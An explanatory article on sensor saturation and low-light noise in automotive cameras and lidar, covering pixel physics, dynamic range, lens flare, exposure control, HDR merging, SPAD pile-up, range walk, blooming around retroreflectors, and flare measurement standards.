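# Sensor saturation in cameras and lidar, and the confident errors it causes in automated driving

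## How cameras and lidar measure light, and what saturation is

A light sensor is saturated when it has reached the top of its measuring range, so that more light no longer changes its reading. On road vehicles, saturation affects cameras, which record the light arriving from a scene, and lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return. A low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate a camera, and a reflective road sign can saturate a lidar. Darkness has the opposite effect and leaves the camera with too little light to measure. Cars that steer and brake by themselves depend on software that reads these sensors. When the data are poor, the software may make confident errors, such as missing a pedestrian or detecting an obstacle on an empty road without indicating any uncertainty.

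### From photons to a pixel value

A camera's image sensor is a grid of pixels, small patches of silicon that release electrons when light strikes them. Light arrives in discrete packets called photons. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, sets out the chain of events in its standard for measuring cameras. While the exposure lasts, photons hit the pixel, and a certain fraction of them, the quantum efficiency, each free one electron. The electrons pile up as electric charge. A capacitor turns the charge into a voltage, an amplifier raises the voltage, and a converter turns it into a whole number, the pixel value. In a well-behaved sensor the relation is a straight line:

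pixel value = dark value + K × η × number of photons

Here η is the quantum efficiency, K is the gain (the number of steps the pixel value rises per electron), and the dark value is the pixel's small reading when no light falls on it.

In a hypothetical pixel, half of the photons free an electron, the gain is 0.4, the dark value is negligible, and a 12-bit converter allows values from 0 to 4,095. If 1,000 photons arrive, they free 500 electrons and the pixel value is 200. The value reaches 4,095 at about 20,500 photons and stays there even if two million arrive.

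That flat stretch is saturation. It occurs when the converter reaches its highest number, as here, or when the pixel holds as much charge as it can. *A Review on Digital Pixel Sensors* (2024) calls this maximum charge the full-well capacity, and EMVA notes that the converter normally clips the signal before the pixel is full. The result is the same either way. According to *High Flux Passive Imaging with Single-Photon Sensors* (2019), once an ordinary pixel is full, the error in estimating the true brightness is infinite, because every brightness above the limit fits the reading equally well. If a bright sky and the pale side of a lorry both saturate, their pixels record the same number and the edge between them is lost.

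At the lower end of the range, the limit is noise rather than clipping. Photons arrive irregularly, so a pixel that collects 500 electrons on average will collect somewhat more or fewer in each exposure. The typical fluctuation is the square root of the average, here about 22 electrons. This "shot noise" follows from the physics of light and is the same for every camera. The electronics add further noise. EMVA defines the sensitivity threshold as the exposure at which signal and noise are equal. If the electronics of the invented pixel contribute three electrons of noise, EMVA's formula puts the threshold at about seven photons. Below this level, called the noise floor, the reading varies about as much with a faint object in view as without one.

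Dynamic range is the ratio of the saturation level to the noise floor, and outdoor scenes easily exceed it. A longer exposure does not help, because it lifts dark surfaces above the noise floor but lowers the brightness at which pixels saturate by the same factor.

Poor vision at night is therefore a failure at the lower end of the range, not a form of saturation. Tesla's automated taxi service in Austin, Texas, which relies on cameras alone, is a recent example. In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the main obstacle to longer night hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac, according to a Hindi report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The service had just moved its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m.; at its launch in June 2025 it had run until midnight.

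Suppose that in the invented pixel the tarmac yields 20 electrons per exposure and the kitten 22. The noise on each reading is more than five electrons, so a single pair of readings can't reliably show the difference of two. Software can recover part of the difference by averaging neighbouring pixels and successive frames, but a small animal covers few pixels and may not stay still.

In most cameras, a dedicated chip called the image signal processor turns the pixel values into an ordinary picture before they reach the software that looks for pedestrians. It removes noise, reconstructs colour, adjusts the white balance and compresses the result. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers designed these operations for human viewers, and that noise removal can also delete fine structure in dark areas and next to overexposed ones. The paper also shows that saturation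 need not affect all colours at once. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and in bright areas where the green pixels were close to their ceiling, the red ones still recorded the outlines of objects. This information survives only if later stages keep it, and no processing can recover a difference that every pixel has clipped.

### Timing a laser pulse

Lidar supplies its own light. The most common kind, which Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, analyses in detail, fires an infrared pulse a few billionths of a second long, waits for the echo and measures the time between the two. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance is half of what light covers in that time:

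d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the measured time. An echo that arrives after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres, and the object is 60 metres away. An error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. By repeating the measurement in thousands of directions, the lidar builds up a "point cloud", a three-dimensional set of points where the laser met a surface.

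A lidar has to distinguish echoes of its laser pulses from noise. Its photodetector, which turns light into an electrical signal, receives sunlight as well as laser light, and its output fluctuates even when no pulse is returning. The timing circuit therefore registers an echo, or return, only when the signal crosses a threshold. Guo sets the threshold at five times the usual fluctuation, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below three in ten million each time the circuit checks. Makers can lower the threshold to gain range, but the lidar then records more spurious points.

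In practice, this threshold serves as the lidar's noise floor. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so a dark object far enough away returns a pulse below the threshold, and the lidar records nothing in that direction, just as when it points at open sky.

Lidars also saturate, and the mechanism is easiest to follow in those that count single photons. Each detecting element in these lidars can register one photon and then needs several nanoseconds to recover, an interval called the dead time. Designers group hundreds of elements together so that some are ready while others recover. Guo models a group of 400, each with a 22 percent chance of registering a photon that reaches it. By Guo's formula, 1,000 photons arriving within one dead time trigger about 170 elements, and 10,000 photons trigger about 398. A hundred thousand photons can trigger no more than 400, so the output barely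 changes even though the light is ten times stronger. Guo finds that this happens with nearby objects, whose echoes are strong.

Retroreflectors, surfaces such as road signs and safety vests that send light straight back to its source, produce even stronger echoes. They also cause pile-up, in which early photons block the recording of later ones, and blooming, in which light spills over to neighbouring lidar pixels. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes both effects in a commercial lidar aimed at a retroreflective stop sign in a laboratory. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the errors can add false objects or hide real ones: an overhead sign may create a phantom wall across a motorway, and a stop sign may hide a child standing beneath it.

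Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. Their wavelength is several thousand times that of visible or lidar light, and radar antennas do not respond to light. Glare and darkness therefore have little effect on radar measurements. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor illumination.

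### From sensor data to objects

An object detector, usually a neural network trained on many labelled images or point clouds, turns the sensor data into a list of road users. Each entry has a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score normally describes only the most likely label (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). Engineers choose a cut-off, such as 0.5 (*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, 2025), and the system discards every entry that scores below it. With that cut-off, the braking system receives no entry for a pedestrian whose box scores 0.42.

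Two kinds of detector error matter for saturation. A missed object is a real object that the detector gives no box, and a false object is a box with nothing real behind it. Researchers test for both by measuring how much each predicted box overlaps with a box that a human annotator drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) counts a match when the overlap is at least one half, and a false object in the background when the overlap with every real object is below one tenth. In between, the detector has found something but placed the box badly.

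Lowering the cut-off makes a detector miss fewer objects but report more false ones, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers usually set the cut-off once, using data that resemble the training data, and the balance may not hold on different data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector was trained on one collection of street images and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects.

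A detector gives a score with each false object it reports, but no score for an object it misses. Other software can examine the score, which should be low when the detector is often wrong (the agreement between scores and results is called calibration). *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) observes that object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied. A detector may therefore draw no boxes both on a stretch of road it has examined and found clear and on a stretch where glare has wiped out the image.

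To reduce such errors, many vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. A system may merge the measurements before looking for objects, or run a separate detector on each sensor's data and then merge the lists of detected objects. Cameras provide the detail needed to tell a cyclist from a signpost, lidar provides shape and distance, and radar provides speed. Possenti and colleagues caution that a fused result can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is at fault.

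### Who is driving

The consequences of a confident error depend on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation from 0 to 5, with the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance. They may steer and brake at the same time, but the human is still the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", in the words of PAVE's public information sheet *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. This is called automated driving.

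Level 3 is awkward because the human may look away but has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over but works only in limited areas, while a Level 5 system would work everywhere. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the levels this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), vehicles that need little or no human driving were generally confined to specific services in selected US cities as of March 2026.

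With driver assistance, a person can in principle notice the lorry that the camera has missed, but may not do so in practice. NTSB, the US crash investigation agency, reports in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that drivers using partial automation can disengage from the task for extended periods. A sun low enough to saturate a camera may also dazzle the driver. In a vehicle with no human supervising, the system has to deal with the failure alone.

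Proposals differ on how a vehicle should handle an unreliable sensor. Tesla uses only cameras and tries to get more out of the light they measure. Musk has argued that adding lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their data may conflict, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Waymo, Alphabet's automated taxi company, combines cameras, lidar and radar. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) gives Waymo's reasoning that cameras alone bring quick early progress but make the step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent very hard. Others would have the vehicle detect when its sensors are blinded and then warn, slow down or stop, which fits the NTSB's recommendation that manufacturers restrict automated control to the conditions they designed it for.

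## How glare and darkness corrupt a camera image

How much a better camera could help depends on where the image goes wrong, because software can repair only some kinds of damage. Light from the road first passes through the windscreen and the lens, which scatter some of it. The pixels then collect light for as long as the exposure lasts, and may collect too much or too little. Many cameras also merge several exposures into one picture, which introduces other errors.

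### The brightness range of a road scene

Manufacturers usually give a sensor's dynamic range in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(full-well capacity / read noise)

Read noise is the noise that the electronics add to every reading. It is measured in electrons, as is the pixel's capacity. Each factor of ten in brightness adds 20 dB, and each doubling adds about 6 dB. A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of two covers a ratio of 5,000 to 1, or 74 dB. Dividing capacity by read noise slightly overstates the range, because it leaves out the noise of the light itself. With the European Machine Vision Association's definition of the noise floor, the same pixel covers about 72 dB.

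*Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) gives tunnel mouths and a low sun at dawn or dusk as obvious examples of road scenes with a wide brightness range. As a rough calculation for the low sun, suppose direct sunlight reaches the car at 20,000 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface). The sun's disc is half a degree across, so its brightness must be about 300 million candelas per square metre. Tarmac in the shadow of a lorry, which receives perhaps 5,000 lux of skylight and reflects a tenth of it, has a brightness of about 160 candelas per square metre. The ratio is nearly two million to one, or 125 dB, which is more than 350 times the range of the 74 dB sensor.

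Losing the sun's disc does no harm in itself, but when the exposure suits the shade, the sky around the sun, reflections from a wet road and pale vehicles in direct sunlight also clip. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025), a method for designing cameras together with the software that uses them, works with 8-bit images, in which pixel values stop at 255. If one surface is 3 times too bright for the exposure and its neighbour is 300 times too bright, their values should be 765 and 76,500. Both pixels read 255, so the image loses the hundredfold difference in brightness.

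A shorter exposure recovers the difference between the two surfaces but loses detail in darker areas. At a third of the exposure, the first surface just fits within the sensor's range, while the second is still a hundred times too bright. At one three-hundredth, both fit, but a mid-grey surface that previously read 128 now reads 0.4, which rounds to zero.

Clipping also changes colours. If a red signal lamp should produce values of 2,000 in red, 400 in green and 300 in blue, all three channels stop at 255 and the lamp appears white.

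### Light that scatters in the lens

Clipping affects only the pixels that receive too much light, but scattering inside the lens carries light from a bright source to pixels that should be dark. The International Organization for Standardization's standard (ISO, 1994) describes veiling glare as stray light that reaches the image along with the light that forms it, and that can lower contrast. A common cause is repeated reflection between lens surfaces. McCann Imaging's *Camera Veiling Glare* explains that every surface between air and glass reflects a little light, which forms a faint additional image. When these images are completely out of focus, they add up to a general fog.

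In the low-sun scene, if the lens scatters 1 percent of the sunlight evenly over a picture 60 degrees wide and 60 degrees high, the veiling glare has a brightness of about 200 candelas per square metre, more than the 160 of the shaded tarmac. Through a perfect lens, the tarmac would be twice as bright as a pedestrian in dark clothes. With the glare added, the pedestrian's brightness is 280 and the tarmac's is 360, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. The difference is still 80, so software that estimates the glare can subtract it, but the software cannot subtract the extra photon noise that the glare adds. Veiling glare is therefore partly reversible, unlike clipping, but it permanently hides faint objects once its noise exceeds their contrast.

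Lens flare is a more local effect. According to the camera-testing company DXOMARK, it includes ghost images, halos and petal-shaped patterns caused by lens elements, coatings, filters and protective covers. Two reflections of half a percent each would send one forty-thousandth of the sunlight to a second spot in the picture. Spread over a patch ten times as wide as the sun's image, this light would still have a brightness of more than 70, nearly half that of the shaded tarmac. The picture would then show a bright shape on the road where there is no object.

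Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) note in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* that light arriving at an oblique angle, near the edge of the field of view or just outside it, is often the most likely to cause glare. They were planning tests for a camera that watches the area behind a reversing truck at a loading dock. Their driving simulator could not reproduce such glare reliably, so for tests with a low sun in the critical direction they used a scale-model truck with a physical camera instead. Tests that rely on simulation alone may therefore understate the problem.

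Lens flare is especially likely in ageing cameras whose lenses have gathered dust or scratches, according to *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (2026), from Ghent University and the research centre imec. By day the sun is usually the main source, while at night traffic lights, streetlamps and headlights each add their own pattern, often in different colours. The paper also found that software that removes flare from the image before detection sometimes deletes or distorts real lights, including traffic signals.

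Plutino, Bagnati and Rizzi (2024), in *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement*, measured in a dark room how much a lens reduces a camera's dynamic range. They put a row of grey patches on transparent film in front of a light box, stacking up to five copies to deepen the darkest patches, and photographed them through four lenses with an ordinary Canon camera. They combined exposures to keep clipping and sensor noise from affecting the result, and compared the camera's readings with those of a light meter.

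With up to three layers, the lens made little difference. With five, the light meter measured a ratio of about 10,500 to 1 between the lightest and darkest patches, but the image taken through one 24-millimetre lens had a ratio of only about 4,100 to 1, a loss of about 8 dB. Depending on the lens, the darkest patch came out 2.5 to 3.75 times too bright relative to white. Across all setups, the captured range was 48 percent smaller on average.

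Car cameras have different lenses and often sit behind a windscreen, so these figures do not transfer directly, but adjusting the exposure cannot restore the contrast in their images either. A shorter exposure dims the fog and the scene alike. Taking several exposures does not help, as McCann Imaging notes, because the fog has already narrowed the range of light that reaches the sensor.

### The delay of automatic exposure

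A car drives through scenes of very different brightness, so an automatic exposure controller keeps adjusting the camera's exposure time and gain, typically measuring one frame to set the values for the next. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026), a paper on reading a driver's pulse from video, reviews such controllers and notes that conventional ones apply a single setting to the whole image and that those using feedback may lag when the light changes abruptly.

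A tunnel exit can cause problems with both glare and darkness. In *Bracketing Shows the Way*, Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vehicle leaving a tunnel lit at 30 lux for daylight of 80,000 lux. They estimate that the brightness range there, including the differences between dark and pale surfaces, can reach 120 dB, while an 8-bit image can in theory cover 48 dB. Their cameras had a wide adjustment range of about 96 dB, with exposure times from 19 microseconds to 5 milliseconds and 48 dB of gain. But no single setting suits both the tunnel wall and the sunlit road, and changing settings takes time.

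Saturation slows the exposure change. A simple controller might aim for an average pixel value of 128. If the whole frame clips, the average is 255 whether the scene is ten or a thousand times too bright, so the controller only halves the exposure each frame. Going from 30 to 80,000 lux, a factor of nearly 2,700, takes about eleven halvings. At 30 frames per second and 32 metres per second (115 kilometres per hour), the car covers almost 12 metres during the adjustment. Commercial controllers may take larger steps, and in practice the bright tunnel mouth grows gradually in the picture, so the controller can start earlier. But while the exposure is set for the tunnel walls, the road beyond the mouth stays clipped, and a stationary vehicle just outside may not be visible in the image.

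Gamache and colleagues tested how saturation affects software that works out a vehicle's position from camera images. They drove a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car out of a tunnel under a road at 4.3 metres per second. They lowered the camera's frame rate to four per second, so the car moved as far between frames as a full-size car would at a motorway speed of 32 metres per second with a camera recording 30 frames per second. With ordinary automatic exposure, saturated frames lacked the distinct points the software needs to track the car's movement. A camera that cycled through three exposures, together with software written to use all three, cut the position error by 78 percent.

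The experiment overstates the benefit for a complete car, because the researchers programmed their software to assume no movement whenever the images gave too little evidence, whereas a car would fall back on wheel-speed and motion sensors. Entering the tunnel caused no comparable trouble, since the light fell more gradually there.

Controllers that anticipate the change can help, and researchers have trained several with machine learning. However, an earlier comparison, cited by Gamache and colleagues, found ordinary automatic exposure hard to beat for tracking position. A field benchmark, *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025), shows why no setting is best in all conditions. In its example images, one method handled direct sun glare best by choosing shorter exposures, but this made its images darker than those of the other methods.

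### Too few photons

In the dark the controller lengthens the exposure and raises the gain, and neither is free. Shot noise, also called photon noise, is √N for a pixel that collects N electrons. Combined with a read noise of r electrons, this gives

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

The gain does not appear in the formula, because it multiplies signal and noise alike. The noise model that Yan and colleagues fitted to a commercial camera has the same two parts, one that depends on the light and one that does not. For a read noise of two electrons, the formula gives these values:

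| Electrons collected | Noise (electrons) | Noise as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 5.4 | 22% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 71% |

Although the noise is largest in the bright parts of the picture, it is largest relative to the signal in the dark parts. A single pair of readings could not reliably show the 10 percent difference between the grey kitten and the tarmac at about 20 electrons, but the difference would stand out clearly at 10,000. A perfect sensor with no read noise would do little better in the dark, because photon noise alone would be 20 percent of the signal at 25 electrons.

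The remaining way to gain signal is to collect more light. Quadrupling the exposure time halves the relative noise but can blur the image. If a camera turns at 10 degrees per second with the car, a 20-millisecond exposure blurs every object across 0.2 degrees, or several pixels in a typical forward camera. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review, describes the opposite approach, in which the camera exposes briefly at low gain and software brightens the result. The brief exposure keeps objects sharp and bright lamps from clipping, but it leaves the shadows noisy, so the software has to suppress noise and recover detail at the same time. The review recommends running the software on raw sensor data.

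Larger sensors also help with noise. Yan and colleagues let an algorithm choose the camera for a simulated driving task. At the measured noise level, it chose a sensor area of 36 square millimetres. It chose 81 when they simulated ten times that noise, and 105 at twenty times. However, a larger sensor and its lens take up more room in a car.

### Merging several exposures

To cover both bright and dark areas, many cameras take two or more exposures in quick succession and merge them. The camera uses the long exposure for dark areas. Where the long exposure has clipped, it uses the short exposure's value multiplied by the ratio of the two exposure times. With a ratio of 16, the short exposure clips at 16 times the brightness that clips the long one, which adds 20 × log₁₀(16), or 24 dB. This extends the 74 dB pixel's range to 98 dB, which is still well short of the low-sun scene.

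A larger ratio between the long and short exposures adds range but makes the middle tones noisier. At a ratio of 16, the long exposure collects nearly 10,000 electrons just below the changeover, with 1 percent noise, while the short exposure collects 625 just above it, with 4 percent noise. Raising the ratio to 64 increases the total range to 110 dB and the noise just above the changeover to 8 percent. Designers therefore quote the signal-to-noise ratio at each changeover along with the total range, and often take more than two readings so that each step can be smaller.

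The merged picture is also accurate only if nothing moved between the exposures. A car crossing the road at 15 metres per second travels 12 centimetres in 8 milliseconds, so its bright parts, which come from the short exposure, no longer line up with its dark parts. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) notes that these merging methods blur the picture when the camera moves and produce ghosting, or doubled outlines, when objects move. It describes ghosting as an open problem. Software can align the exposures first, but Gamache and colleagues point out that errors arise particularly where the reference exposure is saturated. The software has no detail to match in those areas.

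Their own system avoids the problem by never merging exposures. One of its three exposures keeps 99 percent of pixels safely below saturation, another keeps 99 percent safely above the dark limit, and the third is halfway between. The software matches image points only between frames whose exposures are at most one step apart. This works for tracking position, but not yet in real time.

Lamps cause a different error because many traffic signals and vehicle lights use LEDs that switch on and off faster than the eye can follow. All About Circuits, an electronics magazine, explains that a short exposure may fall entirely between two pulses, so the camera records a dark lamp. If a signal flashed 90 times a second and was on for a tenth of the time, for example, a half-millisecond exposure would miss the light in about six frames out of seven. LED flicker mitigation makes the exposure long enough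 to catch a pulse, but in daylight a long exposure saturates the pixels, which the short exposure was meant to prevent.

Attackers can also interfere with multi-exposure cameras, as Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Lights, Camera, Attack* on eight cameras, including one used for driver assistance.

### What current sensors reach

Because of these artefacts, manufacturers are moving towards sensors that capture the whole range in a single exposure. Geurts (2026), in *TheiaCel®*, a conference talk for the sensor maker OmniVision, attributes the shift to the need for flicker-free images, good low-light performance and stable quality at all the temperatures a car encounters. One design puts a small and a large light-sensitive area in each pixel. Both are exposed at the same time, but the small one collects fewer photons and so acts like a short exposure. Another design adds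 a lateral overflow integration capacitor (LOFIC), which stores the charge that overflows from a full pixel so that the sensor can still measure it.

A sensor for cars presented at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2025 has pixels 2.1 micrometres wide. According to its abstract, reproduced in Image Sensors World's *IEDM Image Sensors Session Dec 10 (today!)* (2025), it reaches a dynamic range of 129 dB in a single exposure by reading each pixel three times. The signal-to-noise ratio where the readings are joined is 29 dB, which means noise of about 3.5 percent of the signal. A second sensor at the meeting, which the abstract does not describe as automotive, uses a two-stage LOFIC design with pixels 5.6 micrometres wide that hold more than 8.6 million electrons. Its dynamic range is 120 dB. To limit data output, the chip gauges how bright each area is and outputs only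 the one or two most suitable of its three signals.

In a June talk on automotive safety, Mihaychuk (2026), of Sony's semiconductor division, said high-dynamic-range sensors reach up to 140 dB. These sensors have to cope with direct sunlight and bright headlamps, and the usual methods have drawbacks, including secondary pixel areas only about half a micrometre wide and exposures shorter than a tenth of a millisecond. Exposures that short are prone to LED flicker.

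A dynamic range of 129 or 140 dB is nominally enough for the low-sun scene, but these figures describe the sensor without the lens. Plutino and colleagues observe that makers claim 120 to 150 dB for such sensors, while the measured range of complete cameras is typically much lower, mainly because of glare. Better sensors have thus greatly reduced clipping but done little about scattered light.

### How standards measure flare

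Until recently, car makers and their suppliers had no common way to state how well a camera performs in glare. The IEEE Standards Association set up a working group because of what it called considerable ambiguity in how the industry measured automotive image quality. The group's standard, IEEE 2020-2024, came out on 21 March 2025. It covers contrast, flicker, dynamic range, flare, sharpness, noise and geometric calibration. Image Engineering, a test equipment maker whose engineers contributed to the standard, calls it the first internationally recognised image-quality standard for driver assistance.

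Its flare test follows a protocol that DXOMARK says it developed and shared with the committee. A lamp that imitates the sun in size and colour swings around the camera from 160 degrees on one side to 160 on the other, so the test includes light from outside the field of view. The surroundings are dark and the software masks the direct image of the lamp, so any light left in the picture is flare. The test uses raw data so that the camera's image processing cannot hide the flare, and it reports average and worst-case flare in decibels for each angle.

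Imatest's *Stray Light Standards and Recommendations* lists two flare metrics from the standard. Flare Intensity compares the stray light with the image of a matt reference surface, and Normalized Flare compares it with a direct image of the lamp. The two values are not interchangeable, so a buyer comparing cameras has to check which metric each supplier used.

Older ways of measuring glare had gaps that matter for cars. Plutino and colleagues note that ISO's 1994 standard tests only the lens, without the sensor and the processing behind it. The later ISO 18844 uses dark holes in a white field and measures only light that spills over short distances. Imatest's *Making Dynamic Range Measurements Robust Against Flare Light* warns that flare can improve a camera's apparent dynamic range. Stray light lifts the darkest patches of a test chart above the noise floor, and a careless measurement counts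 that light as signal from the patches. According to DXOMARK, ISO is discussing the company's flare metric for a new part of ISO 18844.

The new standard makes cameras comparable, but IEEE describes it as a collection of test methods and metrics and mentions no minimum that a camera must reach. DXOMARK's test bench can include the windscreen, which makes the test more like conditions in a car. However, dust and scratches vary between vehicles, and testing a new camera does not show how much flare it will produce after years on the road.

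## How strong returns, sunlight and fog corrupt lidar data

Lidar works at least as well by night as by day, but very strong echoes, sunlight and fog can corrupt its data. Errors in a point cloud are either missing points, where the laser hit a surface that the lidar did not record, or false points, where the lidar recorded a surface that does not exist. Missing points can hide a pedestrian, and false points can make a car brake unnecessarily. A single measurement can contain both errors, for example when the lidar records a point in empty air and misses the car behind it.

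### Counting single photons

Many newer lidars detect light with single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs). The electric field inside a SPAD is so strong that one photon can set off an avalanche of electrons, which the circuit registers as a detection. The time the circuit then needs to stop the avalanche and restore the field is called the dead time. *VisionSIM* tested a commercial lidar with a dead time of about 11 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 1.65 metres of distance.

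Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Bounds of Ranging Precision in SPAD-Based dToF LiDAR*, point out that a single diode can only signal that light has arrived, not how many photons there were. Photons arrive at random, so if a returning pulse contains m detectable photons on average, the chance that none arrives is e^(−m), and

chance of a detection = 1 − e^(−m)

A lidar fires many pulses in each direction and adds up the detections. For 1,000 pulses and a single diode, the formula gives these values:

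| Average photons per pulse (m) | Chance of a detection | Detections in 1,000 pulses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 993 |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 1,000 |

Between the first two rows, the light becomes 100 times stronger and the count rises about 20-fold. Between the last two rows, ten times more light adds only seven detections. Any signal stronger than 50 photons also gives a count of 1,000, so the count can't distinguish a pale wall from a road sign that returns 100 times as much light.

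Grouping diodes raises the light level at which a pixel saturates. In the *VisionSIM* lidar, each pixel has nine diodes that share the light. At 5 photons per pulse, about four of them fire on average, and at 50 photons nearly all nine do. The pixel's output therefore differs between those two signals, but it saturates at a few hundred photons, which a retroreflector at close range can exceed.

### Why a bright object seems nearer

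The lidar finds the distance by sorting detections into narrow intervals of arrival time, called bins. The fullest bin normally marks the echo. A strong echo distorts the counts because the laser pulse lasts for some time and the diode responds only to the first photon it catches.

Suppose a pulse lasts five nanoseconds, with its photons spread evenly over five one-nanosecond bins. If the echo is weak, the diode rarely catches more than one photon, which may come from any part of the pulse, so the average detection falls in the middle bin. With five photons per pulse, the diode fires in the first bin 63 percent of the time, and the dead time then blocks the rest of the pulse. The average detection comes almost 1.5 nanoseconds too early, so the object seems 22 centimetres too near. With 50 photons, nearly every detection falls in the first bin and the error grows to 30 centimetres.

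Wu and colleagues calculated the same effect for a bell-shaped pulse at four signal strengths. As the echo grew stronger, the peak moved earlier and became narrower. This distance error, caused by pile-up, is called range walk. It can make a reflective number plate seem to float in front of its car, but it doesn't hide objects or create false ones.

Lidar makers can correct part of the error by calibration, because the distortion depends on the strength of the echo. However, Wu and colleagues show that pile-up also destroys information, making distance and brightness harder to tell apart, and that an echo that is too strong gives a less precise distance than a moderate one. At the best echo strength, a single diode could in theory reach a precision of 0.53 × bin width / √(number of pulses). With one-nanosecond bins and 1,000 pulses, that is about 2.5 millimetres, far less than the range-walk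 errors in the example. The calculation leaves out circuit faults, such as false detections triggered by earlier ones.

Dead time can also cause missing points. If a laser beam clips the edge of a road sign and continues to a person one metre behind it, the light from the sign arrives first. When the sign returns an average of three photons per pulse, the diode is ready for the person's echo only 5 percent of the time.

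### Blooming around road signs

Blooming arises inside the lidar. The lens should focus each returning beam on a single pixel, but a small part of the light scatters on the lens or bounces between the lens, the housing and the pixel array. For most surfaces this stray light is too weak to notice, but Gump and colleagues found that retroreflectors return so much light that even one covering a single pixel can affect the pixels next to it.

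Suppose that an ordinary surface returns 0.05 photons per pulse and a sign returns 10,000 times as many, or 500. If 0.1 percent of the sign's light leaks to a neighbouring pixel, that pixel receives 0.5 photons per pulse from the sign, ten times as many as from an ordinary surface. If the pixel is aimed past the sign at a person ten metres further away, it counts about 393 detections at the sign's distance and 49 at the person's in 1,000 pulses. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo then records a false point beside the sign instead of a point on the person.

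Older lidars largely avoided blooming because they spin a small set of lasers and detectors and measure only a few well-separated directions at any moment. Most stray light therefore lands where no detector is active. Gump and colleagues consider spinning a poor design in other respects but say that makers adopted it to avoid glare. Newer lidars replace the spinning parts with a compact, camera-like array of pixels, which makes them smaller and cheaper. In the array that Gump and colleagues tested, the same model as in *VisionSIM*, six rows of 256 pixels are active at the same time, so stray light from one sign can reach more than 1,500 active pixels. The false points therefore form horizontal bands on both sides of the sign.

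To remove them, the researchers first measured the lidar's glare spread function, which gives the share of light aimed at one pixel that ends up in each of the others. They switched off the laser and shone an infrared torch of the same wavelength through a small opening, so its light fell on a single pixel. Because the torch shone continuously, its light spread over all the time bins and caused no significant pile-up. They repeated the measurement at 49 positions and interpolated between them.

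With this function, software can predict how much stray light each pixel receives from the others, and at what distance. But the software needs the true strength of the sign's echo, which pile-up hides. In the example, the diode facing the sign registers a detection in every pulse. If the software counted this as one photon per pulse instead of 500, it would predict a leak 500 times too weak. Gump and colleagues therefore estimate the strength from the width of the echo, since stronger echoes are narrower. A precomputed table converts the width into a strength and a distance correction for range walk.

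The software then compares the number of detections in each echo, Y, with the number that stray light alone should produce. If the echo has at least as many as expected, its confidence is

C = −ln(probability of exactly Y detections from stray light alone)

Otherwise the confidence is zero. This number rates a single echo and is separate from an object detector's confidence score. In the example, the software predicts 393 detections from stray light at the sign's distance and counts 393, which gives a confidence of about 4. At the person's distance, it might predict one stray detection but count 49, which gives about 147. The software chooses the echo with the highest confidence instead of the brightest one, so it keeps the person and drops the false point.

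A person standing at the same distance as the sign is harder to detect because both echoes fall into the same bins. The pixel would count about 423 detections, compared with 393 from stray light alone. That excess of 30 is only twice the count's normal fluctuation of about 15, so the lidar needs more pulses to detect the person reliably.

Gump and colleagues tested this case with a black mannequin representing a child crossing the road, placed at the same distance as a stop sign and a traffic drum. Their method recovered the mannequin's echo from the glare. It also removed the glare from a high-visibility vest while keeping the wearer, whom more aggressive filters may delete along with the false points. Other scenes included traffic cones and a number plate. For comparison, they covered the reflective parts with black paper and tape and measured the distances again.

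They scored each method by its root-mean-square distance error, an average in which large errors count more, and by the share of pixels within 1 percent of the correct distance. They also ran a neural network trained on synthetic examples to recognise glare. It performed poorly on the cones and the vest, whose shapes are more complex than those of the signs in its training data.

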